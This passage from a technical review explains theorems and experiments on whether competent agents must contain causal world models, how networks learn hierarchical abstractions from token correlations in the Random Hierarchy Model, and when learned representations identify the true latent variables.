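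If the agent has some regret, the observer can estimate p less exactly. An agent that can lose up to 0.05 points per guess on average may switch anywhere between about q = 0.59 and q = 0.66, so the observer can conclude only that p is between about 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow at most in proportion to the regret. The recovered model can also miss weak causal links. For example, this agent could ignore an effect that raised Fido's chance of barking from 50% to 52%. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret under these shifts.

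The theorem has exceptions, such as environments where a variable changes an outcome's spread but not its average, and so never affects the best decision. The agent must cope with shifts caused by interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe, but not with shifts caused by new selection biases, such as a change in which people get a biography.

### Agents that pursue goals

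*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that act on their environment. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The agent can see the full state of the environment, and each goal is a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. The paper defines a world model as a set of transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state.

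An observer can also work out these probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a door 20 times, and its first action commits it to a bet that the door will open either at most k times or more than k times. It succeeds if the bet is right. If the door opens on 30% of pushes, a good agent bets on "more than k" for k up to 5 and on "at most k" from k = 6. The observer can infer the 30% from the switch at 6 out of 20.

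For an agent whose chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. So an agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it does reasonably well on very long goals compared with the best possible agent. But an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

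They also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely on some goals. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Pursuing many goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to many shifts. The transition probabilities include the effects of the agent's own actions, but an agent usually can't tell from them whether one part of a state affects another at the same moment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly without knowing this, but needs to know it to adapt when someone else changes one of those parts.

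Both theorems show that a system's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. They don't show that the system has separate internal variables for the causes, or that it plans with them. A table listing the right decision for every shift would also satisfy the first theorem. Richens and colleagues similarly say that their proof does not establish how an agent uses the model or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

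### Why the results are compatible

The causal hierarchy theorem is compatible with the theorems about agents. It shows that observations alone generally do not determine causal structure, while the theorems about agents show that any agent with a certain level of competence must have learned that structure. Together they imply that observations alone cannot guarantee that competence.

Suppose, for example, that an agent has learned only from the log and plays the guessing game with q = 0.8. Fido will bark with probability 0.64 if Rex sets him off and 0.40 if Rex has no effect. Guessing "barks" has a regret of 0.20 if Rex has no effect, and guessing "quiet" has a regret of 0.28 if he does. If the agent mixes the two guesses to make the larger of its regrets in the two worlds as small as possible, that regret is still about 0.12. An agent with lower regret in both worlds must have information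 that the log lacks.

Richens and Everitt draw the same conclusion. Training an agent to do well across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but it cannot learn one that its training data leave undetermined. Their theorem establishes that a robust agent has the causal information, but not where that information came from. It could have come from interventions, data gathered under different conditions, or assumptions that the designer built in. The learner could also have favoured the right explanation by luck.

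None of this shows that a model with a low loss on its own corpus has learned causes. The theorem requires low regret under many sets of conditions, and held-out text from the same corpus tests the model under only one. A predictor trained on the dogs' log gets the same score on new entries whichever explanation is true, and it can get the best possible score without encoding what happens when the neighbour makes Rex bark.

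A web corpus is more varied than the log. It mixes many sources, and some of its texts report interventions, so it may contain causal information that a plain record of events lacks. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts will have learned part of the causal model. But a model can have a low average loss over a mixture of sources and still have a high loss on some of them. The sources also differ partly through selection, which is not among the shifts in the theorem. Applying the theorem to a language model would require measuring how well the model does after specific interventions, including ones rare or absent in its corpus.

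## How abstractions are built from correlations between tokens

A model has to learn which details an abstraction should group together unless a person specifies them. Text contains evidence it can use to learn this. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1968 that words occur in similar contexts if and only if they have similar meanings. *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) repeats one of Harris's examples, in which "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost identical contexts and so count as synonyms, while "oculist" and "lawyer" do not.

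Studying how a network learns such groups is hard with real language because nobody knows the true hidden structure behind a sentence. Researchers therefore use the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024. It generates sentences from known hidden symbols, so researchers can check whether a network has found them.

### A grammar small enough to expand by hand

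Four numbers describe a grammar of this kind:

- L is the number of hidden levels above the visible tokens.
- v is the number of different symbols at each level.
- m is the number of rules for expanding each hidden symbol.
- s is the number of lower-level symbols that each rule produces.

The rules are random, except that no two symbols may share an expansion. Every grammatical tuple (an ordered group of s symbols) therefore has only one possible parent. All the rules for a symbol are equally likely, and a sentence has s^L tokens.

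Here is an invented grammar with L = 2, v = 3, m = 2 and s = 2:

| Level | Symbol | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (top) | P | A B | C C |
| 2 (top) | Q | B C | A A |
| 2 (top) | R | C A | B B |
| 1 | A | x y | z z |
| 1 | B | y x | x z |
| 1 | C | y y | z x |

The grammar generates a sentence by drawing a top symbol at random, say P, and then one of its rules, say the first, which gives A B. If A expands by its second rule and B by its first, the sentence is zzyx. If A expands by its first rule instead, the sentence is xyyx. The pairs zz and xy are synonyms in this grammar because swapping one for the other leaves the sentence grammatical and the rest of its derivation unchanged. The grammar produces 24 of the 81 possible four-token strings, all equally often.

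### Grouping tuples by their contexts

A learner that sees only the sentences can count which token comes third after each opening pair. With unlimited data it would find these percentages:

| Opening pair | Hidden parent | Third token is x | Third token is y | Third token is z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy or zz | A | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| yx or xz | B | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| yy or zx | C | 25 | 25 | 50 |

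Six opening pairs show only three patterns, so the learner can sort the pairs into three groups without knowing the hidden parents. These groups match A, B and C except for their names. The learner can then replace each pair with its group's name and look for patterns among the names. In a deeper grammar, it would group pairs of names in the same way, then pairs of those groups, and so on.

*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) proves that synonyms, meaning tuples with the same parent symbol, have identical contexts at every level. A tuple determines its parent, because no other symbol expands into it. Once the parent is fixed, the choice among its rules does not affect the rest of the sentence, so two tuples with the same parent have the same correlations with everything outside them.

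Finding the groups makes prediction much easier. In a grammar with L = 5 and s = 2, a sentence has 32 tokens, and the last one depends on the other 31 through only five variables: the token next to it and four hidden symbols, which summarise successive blocks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens before that. A model that had to learn from whole contexts would need an enormous corpus, because nearly every long context is new. The hidden symbols are therefore abstractions, but they need not be causes of anything in the target domain.

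The method works only if the grammar forbids some tuples. With m = 3 instead of 2, all nine pairs in the example would be grammatical, all 81 strings would be equally likely, and no token would carry information about any other. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) also cites earlier work on rules chosen to remove the correlations relevant to a task. Such rules make learning long sentences virtually impossible, so the good results depend on the rules being typical rather than the worst possible.

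### Why the top symbol needs labels

Even unlimited text would not show which pairs of level-1 symbols come from P, which from Q and which from R. The six pairs AB, CC, BC, AA, CA and BB are equally common, and each fills the whole sentence, so no context distinguishes them. Six pairs can be sorted into three groups of two in 15 ways, and all 15 produce the same sentences with the same probabilities, just as several explanations fitted the log of the barking dogs.

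Korchinski and colleagues note that the same holds for any grammar of this kind. However, a learner that has recovered the lower levels needs few labelled sentences to learn the rest, on the order of v × m. In the example, one labelled sentence for each of the six pairs is enough. A learner without the lower levels would face 24 apparently unrelated strings.

### Why higher levels take more data

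Counts from a finite corpus are noisy. In 60 sentences from the small grammar, each opening pair appears about ten times, which is too few to distinguish 50% from 25% reliably. A learner can group two tuples only when the difference between groups is larger than this noise.

Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, calculate when this happens. Suppose a learner that predicts tokens has recovered the symbols up to level ℓ − 1 and now wants to group them into level-ℓ symbols. It has to measure the correlation between a tuple of level-(ℓ − 1) symbols and a visible token elsewhere. For large v and m, the typical size of this correlation is

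1 / √(v³ m^(ℓ+3))

while the noise from a corpus of P sentences is about

1 / √(v² m P)

The two are equal when P is about v × m^(ℓ+2). Each level takes m times as much data as the one below it, because the path between the tuple and the token gets one rule longer, and every random choice of rule along that path weakens their correlation. So as the number of training sentences grows, a model should learn the lowest hidden symbols first and the highest last.

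For a grammar with v = 10, m = 4 and L = 5, the formula gives the numbers in the middle column, ignoring constant factors:

| Hidden level | Sentences needed, v × m^(ℓ+2) | Sentences needed, v × m^(2ℓ+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 2,560 | 10,240 |
| 3 | 10,240 | 163,840 |
| 4 | 40,960 | 2,621,440 |

With s = 2, the grammar can produce about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ different sentences, so a model that has learned the rules from about 41,000 of them can handle far more sentences than it has seen. Doubling the sentence length adds one level and multiplies the data requirement by only four.

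The last column applies to transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, when they learn only to predict the last token. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compared them with convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in a sentence. Once a convolutional network has learned to group the tuples nearest the last token, it can group tuples everywhere and then use the groups, which correlate more strongly with the last token than the tuples do. The transformers learned as if they had to detect the weaker correlations of the original tuples at each distance.

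To check this explanation, the researchers removed weight sharing from a convolutional network but kept its connections. This network learned the first two steps about as fast as the ordinary version, then slowed down as a transformer does.

The slower rate may not apply to other training objectives. Korchinski and colleagues trained transformers to predict masked tokens anywhere in the sentence, and the amount of data the transformers needed followed the faster formula. This may be because masking gives the model nearby targets at every position, but the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways.

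### What networks trained on the grammar learn

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained transformers to predict the last token of eight-token sentences generated by grammars with 32 symbols per level. As the training set grew, the loss fell in steps, at roughly the predicted training set sizes. The steps corresponded to using the previous one, three and seven tokens. When the models received only part of the sentence, the loss stopped falling at the corresponding step.

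Cagnetta and Wyart also looked at the network's internal encodings, because a lower loss does not by itself show that a network has formed hidden symbols. In each sentence, they either replaced a hidden symbol with a different one or kept the symbol and chose a new rule for expanding it. An encoding of the symbol should change in the first case and stay the same in the second. Convolutional networks trained on 16-token sentences developed such encodings level by level, at about the predicted amounts of data. The later comparison of architectures found the same pattern in transformers.

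In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a five-layer transformer on 32-token sentences until it reached the lowest possible loss, then examined its encodings. In the first layer, the encoding at the end of each pair of tokens represented the pair's parent. In the second, the encoding at the end of each group of four represented the grandparent. The match between layers and levels was less exact higher up. For example, the third layer already partially encoded a symbol they expected to find only in the fourth.

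Favero and colleagues tested whether diffusion models, which learn to restore data corrupted by noise, could generate grammatical sentences. They checked 1,024 sentences from each model. Models trained on little data followed the low-level rules but broke the high-level ones. For grammars with two hidden levels, the amount of data the models needed grew with m at about the same rate as for a simple algorithm that groups tuples by their correlations. This is fairly good evidence that the networks use the same information as the algorithm, although it does not show that they carry out the same steps.

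Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that they have no proof connecting the grouping argument to how deep networks learn by gradient descent. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn the grammar level by level, but the proof assumes training sentences labelled with their top symbol. These networks learn stand-ins for the rules, because recovering the exact rules is generally impossible without seeing the hidden symbols. Identifiability theorems address the wider question of when learned variables match the true ones.

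### Predicting hidden symbols instead of tokens

In token prediction, the target stays at the bottom of the tree while the learner moves up it. Korchinski and colleagues show that moving the target up as well saves a great deal of data. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. For each tuple, count how often each symbol appears in a nearby tuple that has a different parent but the same grandparent.
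2. Sort the tuples into v groups with similar counts.
3. Replace each tuple with the name of its group, and treat the result as a new text.

In the second round, the algorithm predicts group names from group names, so the path between a tuple and its target is no longer than in the first round. Every level therefore needs about as much data as the lowest one, v × m³ sentences. In the grammar with v = 10, m = 4 and L = 5, the same 640 sentences are enough for all four recoverable levels, while token prediction needs about 41,000.

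The exact theorem says that the algorithm recovers every level below the top with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of sentences is at least

C × [vm + vm³/(1 − f)] × log(Lvm/δ)

where C is a constant and f is the fraction of possible tuples that the grammar allows. The number of levels appears only inside the logarithm. With v = 10, m = 4 and a 1% risk of failure, going from 5 levels to 50 raises the requirement by about 23%. The proof assumes that all grammatical tuples are roughly equally common, that the groups have clearly different contexts, and that the clustering method tolerates small errors.

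The theory predicts that the data requirement grows as m³. In simulations, the researchers estimated exponents of 3.1 for the algorithm and 2.9 for a neural network built to imitate it. They then tested data2vec, an existing latent prediction method. It uses two copies of a network, a student that receives a partly masked input and a teacher that receives the full input. The student learns to predict the teacher's encodings at the masked positions, and the teacher's weights slowly move toward the student's.

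At first, the teacher's encodings mainly reflect the tokens. As the student learns the level-1 symbols, they gradually enter the teacher's encodings, which the student has to predict. This lets the student learn level 2, and the process repeats. On 16-token sentences, the measured exponent was 2.8, whereas predicting tokens should give 5. Transformers of the same size trained on masked tokens did match that expectation.

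The explanation of data2vec is less secure than the theorem about the algorithm, partly because it assumes that gradient descent picks up any correlation stronger than the noise. The experiments also don't show that latent prediction would save as much data on real text. Korchinski and colleagues suggest testing this by training data2vec and a next-token predictor with the same architecture on different amounts of data. A large saving would matter, since leading language models train on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens, over 100,000 times as many as a child encounters before reaching adult-level competence.

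They expect both methods to learn the same representations when data are plentiful. If so, latent prediction would allow abstractions to be learned from less data, but would not make them represent the world more accurately.

### Shakespeare, Wikipedia and web text

Real text has no known tree to compare with a model's encodings, but researchers can measure its correlations. Cagnetta and Wyart did this for lines from Shakespeare's plays and for Wikipedia articles, treating each character as a token. In the Shakespeare text, the correlation between two characters fell roughly as t^(−1.4), where t is the distance between them. Sampling noise falls as P^(−1/2), where P is the number of training examples. The greatest distance at which a correlation is detectable should therefore grow as P^(1/2.8), so doubling that distance takes about seven times as much text.

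They then trained transformers with context windows of different lengths. As the amount of text grew, each model's loss fell and then levelled off, and it levelled off later for models with longer windows. Rescaling the curves according to the formula made them coincide, on both Shakespeare and Wikipedia. The amount of data seems to limit how much context a model can use.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to predict how fast the loss falls as the amount of data grows. The formula uses only two properties of the text: how quickly correlations fade with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. Without any fitted parameters, it closely matched the results for two types of language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and WikiText,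 which comes from Wikipedia.

These results support the part of the theory about how far correlations reach. They do not show that the models build a hierarchy of hidden symbols, because a model that learned longer and longer phrases could have the same limit. Cagnetta and Wyart cite two studies in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler explanation. Neither transformers nor an older type of network consistently learned the hierarchical grammar.

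Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on web text. After 10⁸ tokens, a model produced mostly unconnected words. After 10⁹, it produced phrases that made sense locally, and after 10¹⁰, its text stayed coherent for longer. Image models likewise learned textures and local features before whole scenes. The theory predicts this order, but many other accounts of learning would too.

Cagnetta and Acevedo provide some evidence from trained language models, including Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, and measured how long each feature stayed active as the text went on. Features in deeper layers tended to last longer, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties such as the topic. Removing the long-lasting features made activity at distant positions in the text less correlated. The features are imperfect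 substitutes for the true latent variables, so these results are consistent with a hierarchy but do not establish one.

### Rare rules and sentences of varying shape

Real language also differs from the basic grammar because some expressions are far more common than others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) models this by giving the rules at one level probabilities that fall as a power of their rank. The amount of data needed to learn a rule is inversely proportional to its probability. If the probabilities of four rules are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, the rarest takes 16 times as much data to learn as the most common.

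A learner cannot deduce the rare rules from the common ones, because the expansion xy gives no evidence that zz has the same parent. Yet for next-token prediction, the unequal probabilities did not change the overall rate at which the loss approached its final value. Average loss can therefore improve smoothly even though the model has not yet connected rare expressions with their common synonyms.

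The basic model also simplifies by fixing the shape of the tree. The first two tokens always belong together, so a learner never has to work out where a phrase begins and ends. Parley and colleagues allow each symbol to expand into either two or three others. The same string can then be parsed in more than one way, like "the complex houses" in English, where "houses" may be a noun or a verb. Their learning method compares the statistics of pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, and subtracts the part of a triple's correlation that comes from a pair inside it.

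The method still works, but it needs more data. If expansions into two and three symbols are equally likely, each extra level multiplies the data needed by about 8m₂, where m₂ is the number of two-symbol rules for each hidden symbol. With a fixed tree and the same task, each level multiplies it by m. In experiments, the data needed by convolutional networks and transformers grew as predicted. However, these networks were trained to identify the top symbol from labelled sentences, and Parley and colleagues leave next-token prediction to future work.

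Even this version requires all branches of the tree to have the same depth. In English sentences the depth varies, since a clause can contain another clause, which can contain a third. The grammars are also context-free, meaning the rules for a symbol never depend on what surrounds it. Cagnetta and Wyart note that such rules describe most but not all sentence structures in natural languages. The assumption of perfect synonyms is probably even less realistic, because a writer's choice between "oculist" and "eye doctor" depends on the audience, the period and the rest of the text.

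### When a biased corpus breaks the grouping

The grouping method relies on synonyms appearing in the same contexts, and a biased corpus can break this condition. None of the studies above tests such a corpus, so what follows is an inference from their theory.

In the small grammar, xy and zz both come from A. Suppose the people who compile the corpus filter sentences beginning with zz by their third token, keeping all of those with y, half of those with z and a quarter of those with x. Then y follows zz 50% of the time, and x and z each follow it 25% of the time, which is exactly the pattern for pairs that come from B. A learner that looks only at the third token will therefore put zz in the wrong group, however large the corpus is.

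If a learner uses both of the last two tokens, zz does not match B either, so the learner may give zz its own group and split the abstraction A in two. Too narrow a context can also cause errors in unbiased text. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* points out that two different hidden symbols may have the same immediate neighbours and differ only in their wider contexts. A method that groups sequences by the words just before and after them would merge these two symbols.

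Synonyms still match in a biased corpus if a sentence's chance of inclusion is the product of two factors, one that depends only on the expression and one that depends only on its context, as it was for gender and era in the second encyclopedia. For example, discarding 90% of the sentences that begin with zz, regardless of what follows, would make zz rarer but would not change the relative frequencies of what follows it. The learner would need roughly ten times as much text to place zz correctly.

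A blocklist that removes every page containing a certain word would affect "oculist" and "eye doctor" equally, unless one of them was on the list. A filter that scores the whole page might affect them differently. For example, if it discards pages with too much informal wording, "eye doctor" could push an informal page over the limit where "oculist" would not. The surviving pages with "eye doctor" would then be more formal than those with "oculist". Writers can produce a similar difference without any filter if they use one expression for ordinary cases and its synonym only for remarkable ones.

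Small distortions should do little harm. Korchinski and colleagues prove that the clustering step succeeds if the error in each tuple's context pattern is at most an eighth of the distance between groups. In the small grammar, with unlimited data, clustering would still succeed if x's share after zz fell from 50% to about 47% and y and z gained equally. But the distance between groups shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, so a distortion that is harmless when each symbol has a few expansions could matter when it has many.

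A network may cope better than an algorithm that must assign each expression to exactly one group, because its encodings can represent both what two expressions share and how their contexts differ. But it cannot lower its loss by ignoring a real difference in the corpus. In the filtered corpus, xy and zz predict different tokens, so a model that treats them as the same will predict worse than one that distinguishes them.

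## When learned representations match the variables behind the data

The true hidden variables are known for sentences from the Random Hierarchy Model, but not for photographs or web text. General guarantees of recovering hidden variables come from identifiability theorems. If a theorem's assumptions about how the data arose hold, any model with the lowest possible loss has recovered the hidden variables, up to a specified set of transformations.

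*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) explains that such assumptions are unavoidable because, if independent latent variables pass through an arbitrary nonlinear function, the resulting data do not determine the variables. The paper cites Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen, who proved this in 1999, and Francesco Locatello and colleagues, who revisited it in 2019.

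For example, suppose a collection of photographs shows a lamp, and two independent settings determine each picture: the lamp's height h and its brightness b. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (h + b)/√2 and v = (h − b)/√2

These are also independent and normal with variance 1, and they also determine the photograph, because one can calculate h and b from u and v. A model that encodes u and v therefore fits the photographs exactly as well as one that encodes h and b. But raising the lamp changes both u and v, so neither corresponds to a setting that someone could adjust separately. Other continuous distributions have the same problem, since one can transform each setting to have a normal distribution before mixing them.

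The theorems differ in which changes they leave open:

- Reordering and sign flips: each setting has its own number in the encoding, but it is unclear which number is which, or whether a higher number means a brighter lamp.
- Rotations: the distances between items are right, but each number can mix several settings, as u and v do.
- Linear maps: the encoding also stretches some directions, though a weighted sum still gives each setting.
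- Invertible functions: the encoding contains all the information, but extracting a setting may take a complicated formula.

An analyst can undo a rotation or a linear map with a few labelled photographs, but may need many more to undo an arbitrary invertible function. The theorems are not stated in terms of biased corpora, so the effects of bias described below are inferences from the theorems' assumptions.

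### Contrastive learning

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, make these assumptions:

- The latent variables form a point z on a sphere, which can have any number of dimensions, and all points are equally common.
- Different points produce different data items.
- The two copies in a matching pair come from nearby points z and z̃, with a density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). The dot product z·z̃ is larger for closer points, and κ sets how close they tend to be.
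- The encoder is flexible enough, compares each item with an unlimited number of others, and reaches the lowest possible loss.

They prove that the encoder then recovers z up to a rotation or reflection and a constant scale. As the number of comparison items grows, the loss approaches a cross-entropy between two densities, the true density of z̃ given z and the one implied by the encoder's scores. As in next-token prediction, the loss reaches its minimum only when the two match. The encodings then have the same dot products as the true points, up to a constant factor, and only rotations and reflections preserve all dot products on a sphere.

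A second version of the theorem covers latent variables that fill a box or another convex region. For some pair distributions that treat the axes differently, the learned representation can differ from the latent variables only in their order and signs.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, point out that nobody can check the assumption about pairs without access to the true latent variables. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to match the assumption exactly, but report that in their experiments the encodings stayed close to a linear function of the latent variables even when the mismatch was severe.

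A biased corpus violates the assumption that all latent values are equally common. Suppose the latent variable is the direction a statue faces, and photographers take nine times as many pictures of the front as of the back. A contrastive score measures how much more often two views are paired than they would be by chance. Front views turn up by chance nine times as often, so for the same small difference in angle, the ideal score is lower at the front by log 9, or about 2.2. A lower score requires encodings that are further apart, so training favors an encoder that stretches the front of the statue and compresses the back, a distortion that no rotation can undo.

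### Content and style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the assumption that latent variables are independent or evenly spread. They divide them into content, which augmentation always leaves unchanged, and style, which it may change. Their main theorem concerns an encoder g that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are two versions of an item. The first term is the average squared distance between their encodings. The second is the entropy of the encodings, which is higher when they spread more evenly over the range available to them. If an encoding depended on style, the first term would rise, because style differs between the two versions. The second term favours keeping all the content, because an encoding that ignored part of it would be less varied. Contrastive training approximates this objective when it uses many comparison items.

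Under the theorem, the encoding contains all the information about content and none about style beyond what content implies. The encoding can be any invertible function of the content as a whole, so it separates a lamp from its background but need not separate the lamp's height from its brightness if both are content. The proof assumes that a smooth, invertible function turns the latent variables into the item, that every combination of content and style can occur, and that augmentation can move each style variable to any nearby value. It also assumes that the encoding has as many dimensions as there are content variables.

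The theorem therefore applies even when selection links content and style. If photographers usually find cows in pastures, an encoder can still separate the two, as long as some cows stand on beaches and augmentation changes the background. But a probe that predicts pastures from the encoding may be relying only on the encoded cows, since the two usually appear together. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues with five content and five style variables, predictions from the encoding explained at least 98% of the variance in content. They explained 7% of the variance in style in the simplest case, but 80% when style depended on content.

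If augmentation never varies a style factor, that factor counts as content. Suppose one hospital's scanner produces grainier X-rays, and the developer augments the images by cropping, flipping and recolouring them. None of these changes removes the grain, so an encoder that minimises the training loss must keep it. If that hospital treats the sickest patients, a classifier trained on the encoding can use the grain as a shortcut. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging for this reason.

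They tested real augmentations on Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-generated images with known latent variables. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight. The table shows how well they could recover some of the variables from the encodings. The score for class is the share of correct answers (guessing gives 0.14), and the other scores are the share of variance explained.

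| How the two views differ | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoloured | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Large crops, recoloured | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops, recoloured | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Rendered again with different hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

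Recolouring removed information about hue, and cropping removed information about position, as the theory predicts. Neither alteration changes an object's class, such as teapot or hare, so class should have been content in every row. But with crops alone, the encoder relied on the background hue and largely ignored the class. When the researchers changed the hues in the scene itself and rendered it again, the encoder kept the class perfectly.

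Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Recolouring an image produces colour combinations that the rendering process never would, and the encoder can use any new regularity this creates instead of the class. Altering an image also tends to change several latent variables at once. The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation, unlimited data and continuous variables, but class is discrete.

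They conclude that crops and recolouring together isolate class as the only content. Their scores don't fully support this, because with small crops the encoding also explained 93% of the variance in the spotlight's position. The experiment does show that developers cannot reliably tell from an augmentation's name what it will remove.

### Clustered data and ordinary classifiers

Real images tend to form clusters, such as cows and camels, instead of spreading evenly over a sphere. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem for clustered data in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*. The theorem covers DIET, a self-supervised method that gives every training image its own label and trains a network to identify which image an altered copy came from.

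The theorem assumes that each class has a centre on a sphere and that there are enough centres, spread widely enough. It also assumes that the latent variables of a class's images scatter around its centre equally in all directions, and equally widely for every class. As in the contrastive theorem, different latent points must produce different images. At the lowest possible loss, the encoding recovers the latent variables up to a linear map, or up to a rotation and a scale if the network's final weights have a fixed length. The final weights also identify the classes. Each image has its own set of weights, but images of the same class end up with identical sets because their altered copies have the same distribution of latent variables.

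Reizinger and colleagues show that ordinary classification is a special case, with class labels in place of image labels. They report that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a linear readout of trained models' encodings could recover stand-ins for the underlying factors.

The reason a linear map appears is visible in the log-odds of two classes c and c′ at a latent point z. If the classes are equally common and have centres v and v′, then

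log [P(c | z) / P(c′ | z)] = κ (v − v′)·z

which is a weighted sum of the latent variables. This also helps to show which biases do harm. If the corpus contains ten times as many cows as camels, the log-odds rise by log 10 everywhere. An ordinary classifier can absorb this into a constant for each class, although the network in the theorem has no such constants. If photographers prefer the same poses for all animals, the preference cancels out of the ratio. But if they photograph cows from the side and camels from the front, the log-odds gain a term that depends on animal and pose together. In general this term is not a weighted sum, so the encoding has to bend to fit it. As with gender and era in the encyclopedias, selection does the least damage when the chance of inclusion is a product of separate factors.

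### Agreement is not correctness

For language models, the best-known identifiability results compare models with one another instead of with the world. A language model usually turns a context s into a list of numbers f(s), and each possible token w has its own list of weights g(w). The log-odds of two tokens are

log [q(w | s) / q(w₀ | s)] = f(s)·(g(w) − g(w₀))

Suppose the encoding f(s) contains three numbers. The log-odds of three tokens against a fourth are then three weighted sums of those numbers, and unless the weights are redundant, we can solve for the numbers. A second model with the same predictions has the same log-odds, so its numbers must be a fixed linear function of the first model's. Nelson and colleagues credit this result to Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues. In *All or None* (2024), Marconato and colleagues extended it to models whose encodings have different numbers of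 dimensions. For these models, the linear relationship has to hold only within a linear subspace of each encoding. Linear maps keep parallel lines parallel, so if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" within that subspace in one model, the same is true in every model with the same predictions.

The rest of an encoding can be arbitrary. In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) constructs a perfect next-token predictor whose hidden state includes a component that drifts at random and has no effect on its output. The drift is harmless until someone runs the model by feeding its hidden state back in without producing tokens. In Hong's example, the expected squared error then grows in proportion to the number of steps. Nelson and colleagues also cite a finding that two models can make nearly the same predictions, as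 measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, without having similar encodings.

Nelson and colleagues name the two properties that such results can establish. Statistical identifiability means that separate training runs produce the same encodings, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the encodings match latent variables that helped to generate the data. Ten scales that a factory has set two kilograms too high will agree with one another, but all will give the wrong weight. Similarly, models trained on an encyclopedia that under-records women could all learn the same false link between gender and era. Reizinger and colleagues mention that Roeder and colleagues also found agreement between models trained on different datasets, which is stronger evidence, though different datasets can share a bias.

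Agreement requires weaker assumptions than correctness. Nelson and colleagues prove that encodings in the middle of a network nearly agree across runs, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, if the network's final outputs agree. The remaining discrepancy is at most

ε = C √(2L + L²)

where the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and C does not depend on the model. Reducing L from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound only about threefold, so close agreement requires later layers that hardly distort distances at all.

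An analyst can often remove the rotation with independent component analysis, which looks for the directions that make the numbers as independent as possible. The order and signs of the variables remain undetermined. The method would fail for the lamp, because u and v are as independent as h and b, but it can work when the variables are not normally distributed. It can also find the wrong directions if selection makes variables that are independent in the world dependent in the corpus.

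To show that representations that agree between training runs are correct, Nelson and colleagues assume that the process that generates the data also roughly preserves distances, and that the model reconstructs the data perfectly. They applied the method to a model trained on microscope images of cells. It separated biological differences from technical differences between batches of images, and the model then generalised substantially better to new data. The evidence that the representation is correct comes from knowledge of the batches, which agreement between training runs could not have supplied.

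### Concepts in language models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, link the encodings of next-token predictors to the variables behind the text. They treat a concept as a latent variable with a few possible values, such as tense or sentiment, and assume that the concepts generate both the context and the next token. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. Under three conditions, they prove that

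f(s) ≈ A × (the log-probabilities of all concept values given s) + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. The conditions are:

- The tokens' weights are varied enough, as in the result about agreement.
- The context nearly determines the concepts.
- Seeing one token instead of another changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

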